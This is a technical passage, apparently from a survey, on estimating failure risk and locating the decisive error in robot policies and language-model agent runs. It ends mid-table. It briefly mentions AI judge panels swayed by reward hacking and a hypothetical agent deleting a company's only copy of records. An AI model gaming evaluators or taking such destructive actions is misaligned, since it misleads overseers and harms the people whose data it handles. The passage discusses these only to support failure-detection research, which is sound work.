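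In simulated household tasks, this score did about as well as disagreement between two policies at ranking tasks by their failure rate and at choosing which demonstrations to collect next. It was also up to about 50 times faster to compute. Separate scores for the cameras, the instruction and the robot's own position could show which input was unfamiliar. But the main benchmark mostly tested whether the scores could tell well-covered tasks from poorly covered ones. Within a task, outcomes varied so much by chance that the benchmark provided little evidence about which situations were riskier. Keller and colleagues also stress that an unfamiliar situation need not lead to failure. For example, a new tablecloth can make the camera images very different from the training images without changing what the robot should do.

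*SAFE* (2025) compared several signals on two robot policies that output actions as tokens, using tasks that the failure detectors had not been trained on. The figures are AUROCs for detecting failed runs.

| Signal | OpenVLA | π₀-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Average token entropy | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Variance among ten sampled actions | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Distance from successful runs minus distance from failed ones | 0.69 | 0.85 |

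Entropy did little better than chance. The distance signal did best, but it had the advantage of using recordings labelled as successes or failures. All three figures are for whole runs, which can fail for reasons other than a wrong action.

Ensembles also miss errors that all their members share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that if every AI judge on a panel responds to the same misleading feature, the panel's verdict shifts without any disagreement. Similarly, five cars trained in a simulator without ambulances can all agree on the wrong response to one. Keller and colleagues add that separately trained networks often compute similar functions, which makes their disagreement too small.

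Disagreement between models may be a poor signal of error outside the situations a task policy usually produces, which is where an engineer most needs it. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tested ensembles of world models, networks that predict what will happen next in an environment. Disagreement and prediction error had a rank correlation of 0.68 in situations like those a task policy produces, but only 0.03 in situations produced by random actions. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) found that the correlation in a robot's world model stayed above 0.58 even after controlling for how far ahead the model was predicting. Both results concern errors in prediction, but a policy can still choose well with a poor prediction or badly with a good one.

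### Asking for help at the right moment

A policy trained on CoinRun, a simple platform game, is a clear test case because it is confidently wrong. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained the policy on levels where a coin always lay at the far right, then moved the coin to random places. The policy ran past the coin to the right-hand wall because going right had always earned the reward.

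In one experiment, the policy handed control to an expert whenever a signal crossed a threshold. The experiment compared signals that triggered handovers equally often over 1,000 levels. Entropy and four other signals based on the action probabilities all led to better results than no help, but significantly worse results than handing over at random moments. The signals rarely triggered a handover when the policy met the coin, and triggered the most at the wall, after the mistake.

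Deep SVDD, a novelty detector that learns what training observations look like and flags new observations that differ, did only about as well as asking the expert for help at random. Its requests weren't related to the coin either. Trinh and colleagues suspect that asking at random works well because it brings in the expert early, before the policy has gone wrong.

To find out what was missing, they trained two helpers directly on the new levels to decide when to call the expert. The helper that saw the screen called the expert in 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The helper that saw only the policy's internal representation called less often when the coin was visible (6.1% of steps) than when it wasn't (13.4%), and called near ledges instead. The policy's network had probably never learned to represent the coin, since going right was enough to earn the reward.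 If so, no signal computed from that network can detect this blind spot.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms, and penalised the policy for every request. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random, at a tuned frequency, was among the strongest. Signals based on action probabilities significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in ten environments, so their poor result in CoinRun doesn't hold everywhere. In 15 of the 19 environments, helpers trained with access to the raw observations did better than those given only the policy's internal features or action probabilities.

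## How to estimate the chance of failure, and why it is not the chance of error

Researchers often test error signals on failed runs, because anyone can see that a run failed, while it takes a good reference to see which action was wrong. What such a test measures is how well a signal predicts failure. The probability of failure from a state is its risk, which García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, define following earlier work by Geibel and colleagues:

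ρ^π(s) = the probability that a run of policy π from state s ends in a failure state

García and Fernández call a failure state an "error state", meaning one where the run ends with damage or injury. The name is misleading here, because a run can reach such a state even if the policy makes no errors. If every run ends in success or failure, and the only reward is an undiscounted 1 for success, then the chance of failure from s, ρ^π(s), is 1 − V^π(s).

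If a simulator can return to a chosen state, the easiest way to estimate the risk is to run the policy from there many times and count the failures. At the start of the delivery robot's route, where the true risk is 8.45%, an estimate from 100 runs is typically off by about three percentage points. Rare failures, like rare errors, take many more runs to estimate.

Without such a simulator, an engineer can train a network on recorded runs, labelling every state in a failed run 1 and every state in a successful run 0. These labels are suitable for estimating the risk of failure, even though most of the states in a failed run may have been fine. If 8 of 100 recorded runs through a state went on to fail, the prediction that best fits the labels is 0.08, which is the estimated risk.

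García and Fernández use a much simpler substitute in their own method. The agent stores states it has met, and its risk function is 0 within a set distance of a stored state and 1 everywhere else. In an unfamiliar state, a safe but mediocre backup policy takes over. This is a reasonable way to decide when to be cautious, but it measures unfamiliarity instead of risk, and it assumes that the agent's behaviour in familiar states never leads to failure.

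### Three sources of risk

With the same reward of 1 for success, the performance difference lemma splits the risk into three parts:

ρ^π(s) = [1 − V*(s)] + e(s) × c(s) + expected cost of later errors

The first part is the risk that remains even under perfect play. It comes from bad luck, and it equals 1 in a lost state. The second is the expected cost of the policy's choice in s, and the third is the expected cost of all the errors it will make afterwards. For the delivery robot, the parts are:

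| State | Probability of an error here | Risk | Unavoidable | From this action | From later actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of corridor | 0.30 | 0.0845 | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.0843 |
| Stair edge | 0.001 | 0.0817 | 0 | 0.0009 | 0.0808 |
| Narrow door | 0.20 | 0.0809 | 0 | 0.0800 | 0.0009 |
| Parking | 0.02 | 0.0010 | 0 | 0.0010 | 0 |
| Broken down | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The risk is almost the same at the start of the corridor, the stair edge and the door, although the probability of an error ranges from 0.001 to 0.30. Before the door, nearly all of the risk comes from what the robot will do there. After a breakdown, the risk is 1 and the probability of an error is 0, because no action can help.

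The first part would also include bad luck. If the delivery depended on a lift that is out of order one day in ten, every state before the robot learned whether the lift was working would have an unavoidable risk of 0.10.

Engineers seldom know V*, but a stronger policy can give an upper bound on the unavoidable risk. If a human operator takes over from s and fails in 5% of runs, perfect play would fail in at most 5%. Any risk above that comes from the policy's own choices, at s or later. But a state where the operator always fails may still be recoverable by someone better.

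### When a crash is certain, the choice no longer matters

*Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* gives two driving examples in which danger and criticality come apart. In the first, a collision is imminent and every action leads to much the same result. In the second, a car follows another at a safe distance with more cars on both sides. Holding its speed is safe, but changing lanes or accelerating would cause a crash. Here are some invented probabilities of avoiding a crash after each action:

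| Situation | Hold speed | Brake | Accelerate | Left | Right | Best minus average | Risk after the best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent collision | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Boxed in | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.01 |

Under Huang and colleagues' measure, the best action's value minus the average action's value, the boxed-in car is in a critical state but the car about to crash isn't. The measure correctly identifies where the choice matters, but it's a poor guide to finding crashes.

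The paper used a method called adaptive stress testing to look for crashes. A second program, the tester, controls the policy's surroundings and learns to make the policy fail. The tester usually earns more reward for more probable events, which leads it to likely failures. This requires a probability for each event, and the researchers had no usable probabilities for the manoeuvres of several cars that react to one another, so they needed a different reward.

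Huang and colleagues' measure was one candidate for the tester's reward, but it would have rewarded the tester for boxing the car in and given it almost nothing for making a collision imminent. The researchers instead had people label states as dangerous or safe and trained a classifier on the labels. The tester earned reward for reaching states the classifier rated as dangerous. Where the classifier was unsure, the reward depended more on the distance to the car ahead.

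They compared the rewards on a simulated three-lane highway with 40 vehicles, where the tester chose the manoeuvres of the eight vehicles nearest to the policy's car. For each crash, they calculated the share of states in the run that broke a formal set of rules for safe driving. The best-minus-average reward increased this share slightly compared with a reward based only on the distance to the car ahead. The human labels increased the median from 21% to 32% in one of two starting situations, and raised the results in the other as well.

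The human labels led the tester to crashes preceded by more unsafe driving. These crashes can't be used to estimate how often the policy would crash in ordinary traffic, because the tester chose how the other cars behaved. The classifier also can't separate risk caused by the policy from risk caused by another driver, since it should rate an imminent collision as dangerous in either case.

### Breeding runs that fail

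*STARLA*, the method that Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose, looks for failures with a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly combines and alters its best candidates. Here the candidates are whole runs:

1. Start with a set of random runs of the policy.
2. Favour runs with a low reward, a high predicted probability of failure, or a small gap between the policy's two most probable actions.
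3. Join the beginning of one run to the end of another at a point where both pass through similar states.
4. Occasionally change one state slightly and let the policy continue from there.
5. After at most ten rounds, execute the best candidates and discard any that the policy doesn't reproduce.

Two states count as similar if they belong to the same "abstract state", which means that the policy's value for each action, rounded up to a multiple of d, is the same in both:

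⌈Q(s₁, a)/d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a)/d⌉ for every action a

A larger d merges more states. In CartPole, setting d = 1 reduced about 250,000 recorded states to 1,035 abstract ones.

Zolfagharian and colleagues tested the method on CartPole, where failure meant the cart left the track, and on Mountain Car, where it meant a car in a valley crossed the left-hand border. Random testing had the same number of runs as STARLA.

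| Task | Runs executed | Failures found by STARLA | Failures found by random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 |
| Mountain Car | 2,948 | 466 | 390 |

STARLA found 32% more failures in CartPole and 19% more in Mountain Car. These figures exclude the initial random runs from the testing budget. When the researchers included those runs, the advantage fell to 25% and 11%.

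The random tests also give a direct estimate of the risk of failure, averaged over the starting states, of about 33% in CartPole and 13% in Mountain Car. Because failures are this common, the experiment can't show how well STARLA finds rare ones, and Zolfagharian and colleagues expect failures to be much rarer in real systems. STARLA's search selects for failure, so the 44% of its CartPole runs that failed is not an estimate of risk.

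The classifier that guides the search identified failing CartPole runs with 97% precision (the share of flagged runs that failed) and 97% recall (the share of failed runs that it flagged). But its input is the list of abstract states from the whole run, including the last moments before the cart leaves the track, so its accuracy is little evidence that it could warn of a failure in time.

The researchers also trained decision trees to describe the failures as readable rules about which abstract states occur in a run. The rules had a median precision and recall of about 99% in CartPole, and of 96% and 93% in Mountain Car. One CartPole rule classifies a run as a failure if it includes two abstract states in which the cart is near the right end of the track and the pole leans strongly to the right, but does not include a certain third state. In that third state, the policy can still regain control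 because the cart is further from the end and the pole is more upright.

Zolfagharian and colleagues explain that a policy in this position has "no choice" but to push the cart to the right, off the track. By their definition, however, dropping the pole isn't a failure, so pushing left and letting the pole fall might avoid one. The state is lost if the aim is to keep the pole balanced, but perhaps not if the aim is only to stay on the track. Either way, the rule describes a cart that earlier decisions have already put in trouble.

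### Mapping the conditions in which a robot fails

An engineer may want to know which surroundings make a policy fail before examining individual steps. In *RoboMD*, Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024) run a robot arm's policy with different objects, colours and lighting, and label each run as a success or failure. They then train a network to turn an image and a short description of each run into a point in a 512-dimensional space, so that runs with the same outcome are close together.

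A second policy moves through this space and earns reward for reaching points whose nearest recorded run was a failure. It loses reward for straying far from recorded runs or repeating the same choice. This search needs no further robot runs. It produces a probability for each condition, which Sagar and colleagues interpret as the likelihood of failure under that condition.

This interpretation works for ranking conditions but not for estimating risk, because the probabilities across a fixed list of conditions sum to 1. With 21 conditions, each would get about 0.05 whether an arm failed every time under all of them or half the time under each.

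Sagar and colleagues tested the ranking on 500 pairs, each with one success and one failure. RoboMD ranked the failure higher in 82%, 84% and 76% of the pairs on three tasks, where guessing would get 50%. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, averaged 54% with five worked examples. On 21 conditions that RoboMD had not seen in training, its accuracy ranged from 61% to 80% across four simulated tasks.

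They then retrained a policy for lifting a cube on data from the highest-ranked conditions. Its accuracy rose from 67.9% to 92.8%, compared with 85.5% after retraining on all the known failure conditions, which took about seven times as much data. This is one policy on one task, but it shows that an engineer can sometimes improve a policy without knowing which action was wrong. The policy learns by imitation, so new demonstrations in a difficult condition supply the right actions for the whole task.

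### Alarms during a run

A run-time failure detector estimates the risk of failure while the robot is working and raises an alarm when its score crosses a threshold. *SAFE* trains a small network to do this from a robot policy's internal features. The training data record whether each run succeeded or failed, but not when anything went wrong. Training gives successes and failures equal total weight, however rare failures are, so the score is useful for ranking situations but isn't a calibrated probability.

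In simulation, the better of its two versions averaged an AUROC of 0.78 on tasks outside the training set, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative signal. Failures were much harder to detect on a real robot arm, where no detector exceeded 0.64 on the tasks held out from training. The researchers recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks for this test. In the published examples, the alarm comes after something has visibly gone wrong, such as the arm missing an object but going on to "place" it, or the object slipping out of the gripper.

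A detector can also get a high score just by measuring time. In one simulator, successful runs stop when the task is complete and failed runs continue to the time limit, so a detector that only counted steps would score perfectly. The researchers avoided this by scoring all runs of a task at the same point in time. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in detectors that add up a signal over the whole run. They recognised failures mostly by the length of the run, and therefore late.

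Römer and colleagues' own detector, FIPER, learns only from successful runs and combines two signals over the most recent steps. The first signal measures how unfamiliar the observations are. A network learns to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on observations from successful runs, and it copies them poorly on observations unlike those. The second signal is the entropy of a batch of action sequences sampled from the policy. FIPER raises an alarm only if both signals are high, so an unfamiliar observation doesn't trigger one if the sampled action sequences are similar.

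They tested it on three simulated tasks and two with real robots. The results below are averages over the five tasks. The last column is the time of the alarm in the failed runs that FIPER detected, as a share of the longest run allowed.

| Rule for the alarm | Failed runs detected | Successful runs with a false alarm | Time of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals, simple time-varying threshold | 91% | 35% | 30% |
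| Both signals, conformal band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both signals, conformal constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Either signal, simple time-varying threshold | 100% | 95% | 2% |

The two conformal thresholds use conformal prediction to limit false alarms. For the constant threshold, the researchers record the highest score in each of a set of successful runs and choose a threshold that only a small fraction δ of these scores exceed. If later successful runs come from the same distribution, at most a fraction δ of them should set off the alarm. This doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch any particular share of failures.

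It also depends heavily on the recorded runs. Römer and colleagues set δ between 1% and 10%, but the false-alarm rates were 13% and 16%, probably because the tests included successful runs with altered objects or positions. They had only ten successful runs for the real robots. The next successful run has a one-in-eleven chance of scoring higher than all ten, so no threshold set from those runs alone can guarantee a false-alarm rate below about 9%. *SAFE* sets its thresholds on familiar tasks and applies them to new ones, and its false-alarm rate exceeded the chosen level on three of five benchmarks.

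An alarm is also less useful to an operator when the policy fails less often, because a larger share of the alarms are false. If the policy failed in 100 of 1,000 runs, FIPER with the first rule in the table would detect 91 of the failures and raise 315 false alarms, so only 22% of its alarms would be right. If the policy failed in half its runs, 72% would be right.

An operator can use an alarm to decide when to stop the robot or take over, provided that stopping does little harm and can still prevent the damage. In the imminent collision, an alarm would be accurate but useless. Even when an alarm comes early, such as 30% of the way through a run, its timing doesn't show whether the run could still have succeeded.

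An alarm doesn't show which action to change, because none of these detectors compares the policy's action with an alternative. More accurate detectors wouldn't solve this. If the delivery robot estimated its own risk perfectly and had an alarm set at 5%, the alarm would go off at the first step of every run, 21 decisions before the door. An engineer who then corrected every error in the corridor would gain very little. To find the door, they would have to trace the failures back to the step that caused them.

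## How to find the decisive step by replaying a failed run

A run often fails visibly long after the mistake that caused the failure. Shperberg and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of states:

s₁ → s₂ → s₃ → … → sₙ

Reaching sₙ is a catastrophe, such as a car crash. The agent has two actions in each state of the chain, and both lead to the next state. A monitor can easily recognise the last transition as harmful, but no action inside the chain could have prevented it. The mistake was the action that took the agent into s₁, because the catastrophe was unavoidable from there.

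### Correcting one step and running on

If an engineer can restore earlier states of the run, they can look for the mistake by experiment. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, define the decisive step this way. They write about groups of language-model agents, but the definition also works for a single policy:

1. Restore the state just before step t of the failed run.
2. Replace the policy's action at step t with the correct one.
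3. Let the policy choose all the later actions itself.
4. Check whether the new run, R(t), succeeds.

The decisive step is the earliest one whose correction turns failure into success:

t* = min { t : R(t) succeeds }

*CausalFlow* (2026) uses the same kind of test and reruns every step after the change, because any of them may depend on it. *ReCast* (2026) also takes the earliest such step as the "root cause", but notes that the other steps may contain errors.

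The definition works as written only if the policy and the environment are both deterministic. Suppose the delivery robot breaks down at the narrow door, and an engineer replays the run from the robot's first action in the corridor, correcting that action. About 92% of the new runs will succeed, because the robot usually gets through the door. Under the definition, the first step would then nearly always count as decisive, although correcting it barely changes the chance of success.

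Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, solve this problem with a control that they call a placebo. They restore the state s before the chosen step and let the agent continue several times after a replacement action a′. Then they restore s again and let it continue equally often after its original action a. The score is the difference between the two success rates, which estimates

Q^π(s, a′) − Q^π(s, a)

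For the delivery robot, correcting a wrong action would score about 0.0005 in the corridor and 0.40 at the door. The decisive step is then the earliest one where a correction raises the success rate by more than a stated amount.

Canale and Soulis ran only five continuations after each action, so the standard error for a single correction can be as high as 32 percentage points. Five continuations are enough for an average over their 62 failed runs, but not for finding the decisive step in any one of them. Replay can also give inconsistent answers because, as Xia and colleagues note, changing one step often changes the later prompts and tool outputs.

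The replacement action must not give the agent information it didn't have at that step. *ToolAnchor* (2026) requires the new decision to use only what was already in the record. Otherwise, someone could "correct" an early step by typing a password the agent found much later. In ReplayRCA, another model proposes the replacement after reading the whole failed run. Canale and Soulis therefore delete any explanation attached to the action and shorten its other text, so that the other model can't pass the agent a plan.

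### Measuring the chance of success after each step

Testing corrections requires someone to propose a better action. An engineer can avoid this by leaving the recorded actions as they are and measuring how the policy's chance of success changes during the run:

1. Restore the state after step t.
2. Let the policy continue from there many times, with fresh random choices.
3. Record the share of these continuations that succeed.
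4. Repeat for other steps and look for the step at which the share falls.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to software-engineering agents. The success rate after step t estimates V^π, and the fall at step t is the success rate just before the step minus the rate just after it. Over a whole failed run, the falls add up to the success rate at the start, because the rate ends at zero.

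Here is an invented run, with 32 continuations after each of the first six steps and 32 from the starting state (step 0).

| After step | Continuations that succeed | Success rate | Fall at this step | Share of the total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 0.81 | | |
| 1 | 25 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 4% |
| 2 | 24 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 4% |
| 3 | 7 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 65% |
| 4 | 6 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 4% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 23% |
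| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The largest fall is at step 3. Its standard error is

√(0.75 × 0.25/32 + 0.22 × 0.78/32) ≈ 0.11

so the fall is about five times as large as its standard error. The falls of 0.03 are much smaller than theirs and may be nothing but noise. The fall at step 5 is probably real. If the success rate had stayed the same, all six successes would have come before the step rather than after it only about 1% of the time.

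No continuation succeeds after step 5, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 9% at 95% confidence. A policy with a 9% chance of success would fail 32 times in a row about 5% of the time.

The largest fall identifies the action that most reduced this policy's chance of success, but it doesn't identify the first lost state, which determines how late a supervisor can take over and still save the run. After step 3, the policy still succeeds about a fifth of the time, so the run isn't lost and a supervisor can save it. After step 5, there is little point in letting this policy continue, but a stronger one might still succeed. In the chain of Shperberg and colleagues, the same action causes the largest fall and leads to the first lost state, but this isn't true of every run.

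If the environment is deterministic, the fall also gives a minimum for how much a correction could raise the success rate. The success rate before step 3 is an average over the actions the policy might have taken there, so at least one of them does at least as well as that average. Replacing the recorded action with that one would raise the success rate by at least 0.53, apart from sampling error.

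If the policy nearly always makes the same mistake, correcting that mistake can raise the success rate by far more than the rate fell at that step. Suppose the agent tidying up a company's database always deletes the only copy of the records at step 12. Every continuation from before step 12 also deletes the records, so the success rate is already zero and can't fall when the agent deletes them. Only replacing the delete command would reveal the error.

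### The first fatal step

Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*, prove that under certain conditions a failed run becomes lost at exactly one point. They train small models to operate websites. A stronger model, the teacher, finds the first mistake in each failed run and rewrites everything from there, which requires a clear definition of where a run went wrong.

They call a run recoverable after step t if it isn't yet lost, counting only solutions that fit within the remaining steps. The proof makes four assumptions:

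- The same action in the same state always has the same result.
- The agent has a limited number of steps.
- The run receives a single verdict at the end, success or failure.
- The task is solvable from the starting state.

If the run is recoverable after step t + 1, it was also recoverable after step t, because the agent could have taken the same action at step t + 1 and then followed the same solution. So a run that becomes unrecoverable stays unrecoverable. A failed run is recoverable at the start and not at the end, so it becomes unrecoverable at exactly one step. This is the first fatal step, and a better action was available there. No correction after this step can save the run, so the decisive step as Xia and colleagues define it never comes later.

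Because of the step limit, the first fatal step can come long after the agent goes wrong. Suppose an agent with 30 steps enters a loop at step 5, and finishing the task from inside the loop would take eight steps. The agent can still finish after step 22 but not after step 23, so step 23 is the fatal one, even though the agent does nothing new there. Ishmam and Marino also note that a person might name a different cause than the fatal step, such as a page that the agent misread three steps earlier.

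To check how well the teacher finds this step, two people who hadn't seen its answers independently annotated 200 failed runs from three small models. They marked the step after which success became impossible. Under the strict definition, which counts the remaining steps, the teacher's answer was exact in 7% of the runs, too early in 93% and never too late. When the annotators instead marked the start of any loop that the agent never left, the teacher's answer was exact in about a quarter of the runs, too early in about two-thirds and too late in roughly 10%.

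If the teacher picks a step that is too early, it does little harm in this training method because the teacher only rewrites some extra steps, but picking one that is too late leaves the fatal action in the training data. The strict result is weak evidence that the teacher can find fatal steps, since a program that always answered "step 1" would never be late either.

In a separate test on 15 failed runs, the teacher took over at the step it had identified and completed 14 of the tasks, so those 14 runs were still recoverable at that point. The one failure does not prove that the remaining run was unrecoverable, because a stronger agent might have succeeded.

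### When binary search is valid

Once a run becomes unrecoverable, it stays that way, so binary search can find the first fatal step. The engineer tests the state in the middle of the run, continues in the second half if that state is recoverable and in the first half if it isn't, and repeats until one step remains. Seven tests are enough for a run of 100 steps.

Testing recoverability directly is usually impractical, so engineers test whether the policy itself can still succeed. This can mislead the search, because the policy's success rate can rise again during a run. Suppose an agent makes a bad edit at step 10 of a 40-step run, which lowers its success rate from 0.7 to 0.1. The agent later notices the mistake and the rate recovers to 0.6, but another error at step 30 reduces it to zero. A binary search that begins at step 20 will find only one of the two errors, and which one depends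 on when the agent noticed the bad edit. If it noticed at step 18, the search moves to the second half and finds the error at step 30. If it noticed at step 22, the search moves to the first half and finds the error at step 10.

Researchers have used this kind of search to label steps in mathematical solutions, where restoring a state only requires copying the text written so far. They use the labels to train process reward models, which score each step of a solution rather than only the final answer. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes how an earlier system, Math-Shepherd, had a language model complete a solution several times from each step and scored the step by the share of correct answers. The paper's own method, OmegaPRM, uses binary search to reduce the computation. If at least one completion from the middle step is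 correct, it treats the first half as correct and searches the second half; otherwise, it searches the first half.

This rule looks for the step after which the model can no longer succeed, so in the invented run above it would select step 5 instead of step 3. Its result also depends on the number of completions. Suppose each completion from a certain step has a 10% chance of being correct. With eight completions, at least one will be correct 57% of the time. If the step was wrong but the model occasionally recovers from it, the search will probably pass over the error. If the step was right but the problem is hard, all eight completions will fail 43% of the time, and the search will look for the error too early in the run. Running more completions makes the search less likely to select a correct step but more likely to pass over a wrong one.

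*SCAN* (2025) attributes the noise in such labels mainly to the model that completes the solutions. The success rate measures that model's ability to reach the answer from a step, not whether the step is correct.

Labelling on this principle is nevertheless now used to produce training data in bulk. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) built a set of 773,000 annotated examples using the rule that one correct completion is enough to count a step as correct. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) made the search faster by choosing the starting position based on the problem's difficulty, which was strongly correlated with the position of the first error in a sample of 22,000 incorrect solutions. In the paper's example, this reduces the number of tests from three to two.

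### Replaying software agents

Shen and colleagues use a more cautious search for agents that fix bugs in real software projects. They first run eight continuations from each checkpoint, with checkpoints every five steps up to step 50 and every ten after that. Where the success rates at neighbouring checkpoints differ by at least 0.25, they test the midpoint, and repeat this until they have narrowed the fall to a single step. They then run 32 continuations, instead of eight, on each side of the largest fall. Because they test the whole run first, they can detect a fall that the agent later recovers from, although they could still miss a fall and recovery between two checkpoints.

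They also look for a "point of no return", after which they are 95% confident that the agent's success rate stays at or below 15%. By their formula, 16 continuations without a success are enough to establish this for one state. The point is specific to that agent and the number of steps it has left.

The whole procedure took an average of 331 continuations per failed run. This agent's runs averaged 61 steps, so running 32 continuations after every step of an average run would have taken nearly 2,000.

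The extra continuations around the largest fall are necessary because eight give a very rough estimate of the success rate. If the true rate is 0.5 at two neighbouring checkpoints, the estimates show a fall of at least 0.25 about 23% of the time. The largest of many estimated falls is therefore likely to be exaggerated by chance. This happened often in the study. When Shen and colleagues added continuations, the largest fall sometimes shrank and a smaller, less thoroughly tested one became the largest. In the end, only 13 of the 47 failed runs had 32 continuations on both sides of the largest fall.

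The fitted curve can fall or stay level but never rise, which prevents random ups and downs from looking like many small losses. It also removes real recoveries, but clear ones were found in only two runs.

They call a failure a "cliff" if one fall accounts for at least half of the total loss, and "erosion" otherwise. The invented run above is a cliff. In erosion, the largest fall may be only slightly larger than several others, so calling it the decisive step is false precision.

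Measuring where the success rate falls works only for failures on tasks the agent sometimes completes, because a rate that starts near zero has no room to fall. Shen and colleagues ran the agent eight times on each of 150 tasks. It succeeded every time on 77 tasks and failed every time on 28. They took failed runs only from the 21 tasks where it succeeded between two and six times. Canale and Soulis studied consistent failures, which require testing a correction instead. They kept only failures that the agent repeated in at least two of three new attempts, and excluded runs where repeating the agent's own action led to success more than 20% of the time. In the remaining runs, this control succeeded 3.5% of the time on average.

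Knowing where the success rate falls can help an operator decide when to abandon a run. Shen and colleagues calculated when starting over with the remaining steps would be better than continuing. Restarting at that point raised the expected success rate from 0.44 to 0.57 in their offline evaluation, and they confirmed the advantage with real restarts.

### When one correction isn't enough

Some failed runs have no decisive step because several errors would each have been enough to ruin them. In one kind of ReplayRCA task, an agent has to pay compensation for late deliveries and can be misled by an outdated policy document or by another customer with the same name. Suppose the agent uses the old policy at step 5 and chooses the wrong customer at step 20. If it would still choose the wrong customer after any correction at step 5, then correcting either step alone would not make the run succeed.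 The set of steps in Xia and colleagues' definition is then empty, so it has no earliest member.

*DCFA* (2026) deals with such cases by choosing the step whose correction reduces the failure most. Suppose the agent repeats the mistake about the customer only 90% of the time. Correcting step 5 then raises the success rate from 0 to 10%, while correcting only step 20 leaves it at 0 because the amount is still wrong, so the rule would choose step 5. Once the agent has the right policy, also correcting the customer at step 20 raises the success rate from 10% to 100%. An engineer can find both errors by correcting step 5, keeping that correction and examining the new runs in the same way.

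Canale and Soulis asked 13 models to propose one replacement action for each of their 62 failed runs. For five of the runs, no model proposed an action that repaired the run. There may be no single action that can repair these runs, or the models may have missed one.

In other runs, any one of several corrections would have prevented the failure. An agent might misread the policy at step 5, miss a chance to check it at step 15 and send the payment at step 25. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failed run can have several valid explanations and that an analysis should report all of them. Under the earliest-step rule, the misreading would be the decisive step, but an engineer who wants to add a safeguard might do better to require a check just before the payment.

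### When the earlier state can't be restored

All these methods depend on restoring an earlier state exactly. Canale and Soulis use a simulated online shop with no randomness. Before each intervention, they re-execute the recorded actions and check that every output matches byte for byte. Shen and colleagues re-execute the agent's commands in a fresh copy of its software environment and compare the outputs and changed files after each step, ignoring differences such as timestamps. They could reconstruct only 70 of 94 runs. The others printed values that change from one execution to the next, so the study may under-represent failures in programs that behave unpredictably.

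The policy's own memory is part of the state too. *CounterPlay* (2026), a method for training simulated driving policies, stores the state of the simulator together with the internal memory of every agent. It then chooses where to restart a failed run without running many continuations, by using the value estimates of a trained network:

threshold = V_max − ρ(V_max − V_f)

V_max is the highest estimate among the stored states shortly before the failure, V_f is the estimate at the failure, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. The method restarts from the latest stored state whose estimate is at or above the threshold. In the invented run above, with ρ = 0.5 and V_f = 0, the threshold would be about 0.41 and the restart would come after step 2, just before the largest fall in the estimate. This takes much less computation, but it will choose the wrong state if the network hasn't learned which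 situations are dangerous.

Physical robots can't return to an earlier state so easily. In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026), a robot arm moves back along its path when the predicted probability of failure becomes too high. The arm returns to its earlier position, but any object it has knocked over stays where it fell, and the reversing arm may push it further. Retrying from there may help the robot recover, but it isn't a fair test of whether a different action would have prevented the failure.

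*Rollback* (2026) instead uses a world model to explore other ways a real robot's run could have continued from an intermediate point. The results are only as reliable as the model's predictions, which may be poor for actions the robot has rarely tried. Runs by language-model agents are also hard to replay on live websites, where the content can change between attempts, and after actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email. Without a faithful simulation, an engineer has only the record of the run to work from.

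## How to find the decisive step from the record alone

When a language-model agent's run can't be replayed, an engineer has to judge from the log which step caused the failure. Researchers call this task failure attribution and mostly try to automate it with other language models. Many logs come from teams of agents, where one might plan the work and another browse the web. The engineer then also wants to know which agent was responsible.

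The aim is still to find the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction would have turned failure into success. But here nobody reruns the episode with the step corrected, so whoever reads the log has to imagine what would have happened.

### Three ways of reading a log

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the task together with Who&When, a dataset of 184 logs in which a team of agents failed to answer a question. In 126 of the logs, an algorithm had assembled a new team for that question, and these logs have at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team, and have 5 to 130 steps.

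Three experts divided the logs among themselves. For each log, they named the responsible agent and the decisive step, explained their choice and noted whether they were sure. They were unsure about 15–30% of their labels. They discussed those until all three agreed, and then checked one another's work. The labelling took 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per log. To judge a web search, for example, an expert had to visit the sites to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

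The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the same steps in three ways:

- **Whole log at once:** the model reads everything and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads the log one step at a time and stops at the first step it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this on that half until one step remains.

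The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the model didn't know the correct answer to the team's question.

| Procedure | Agent, short logs | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, short logs | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
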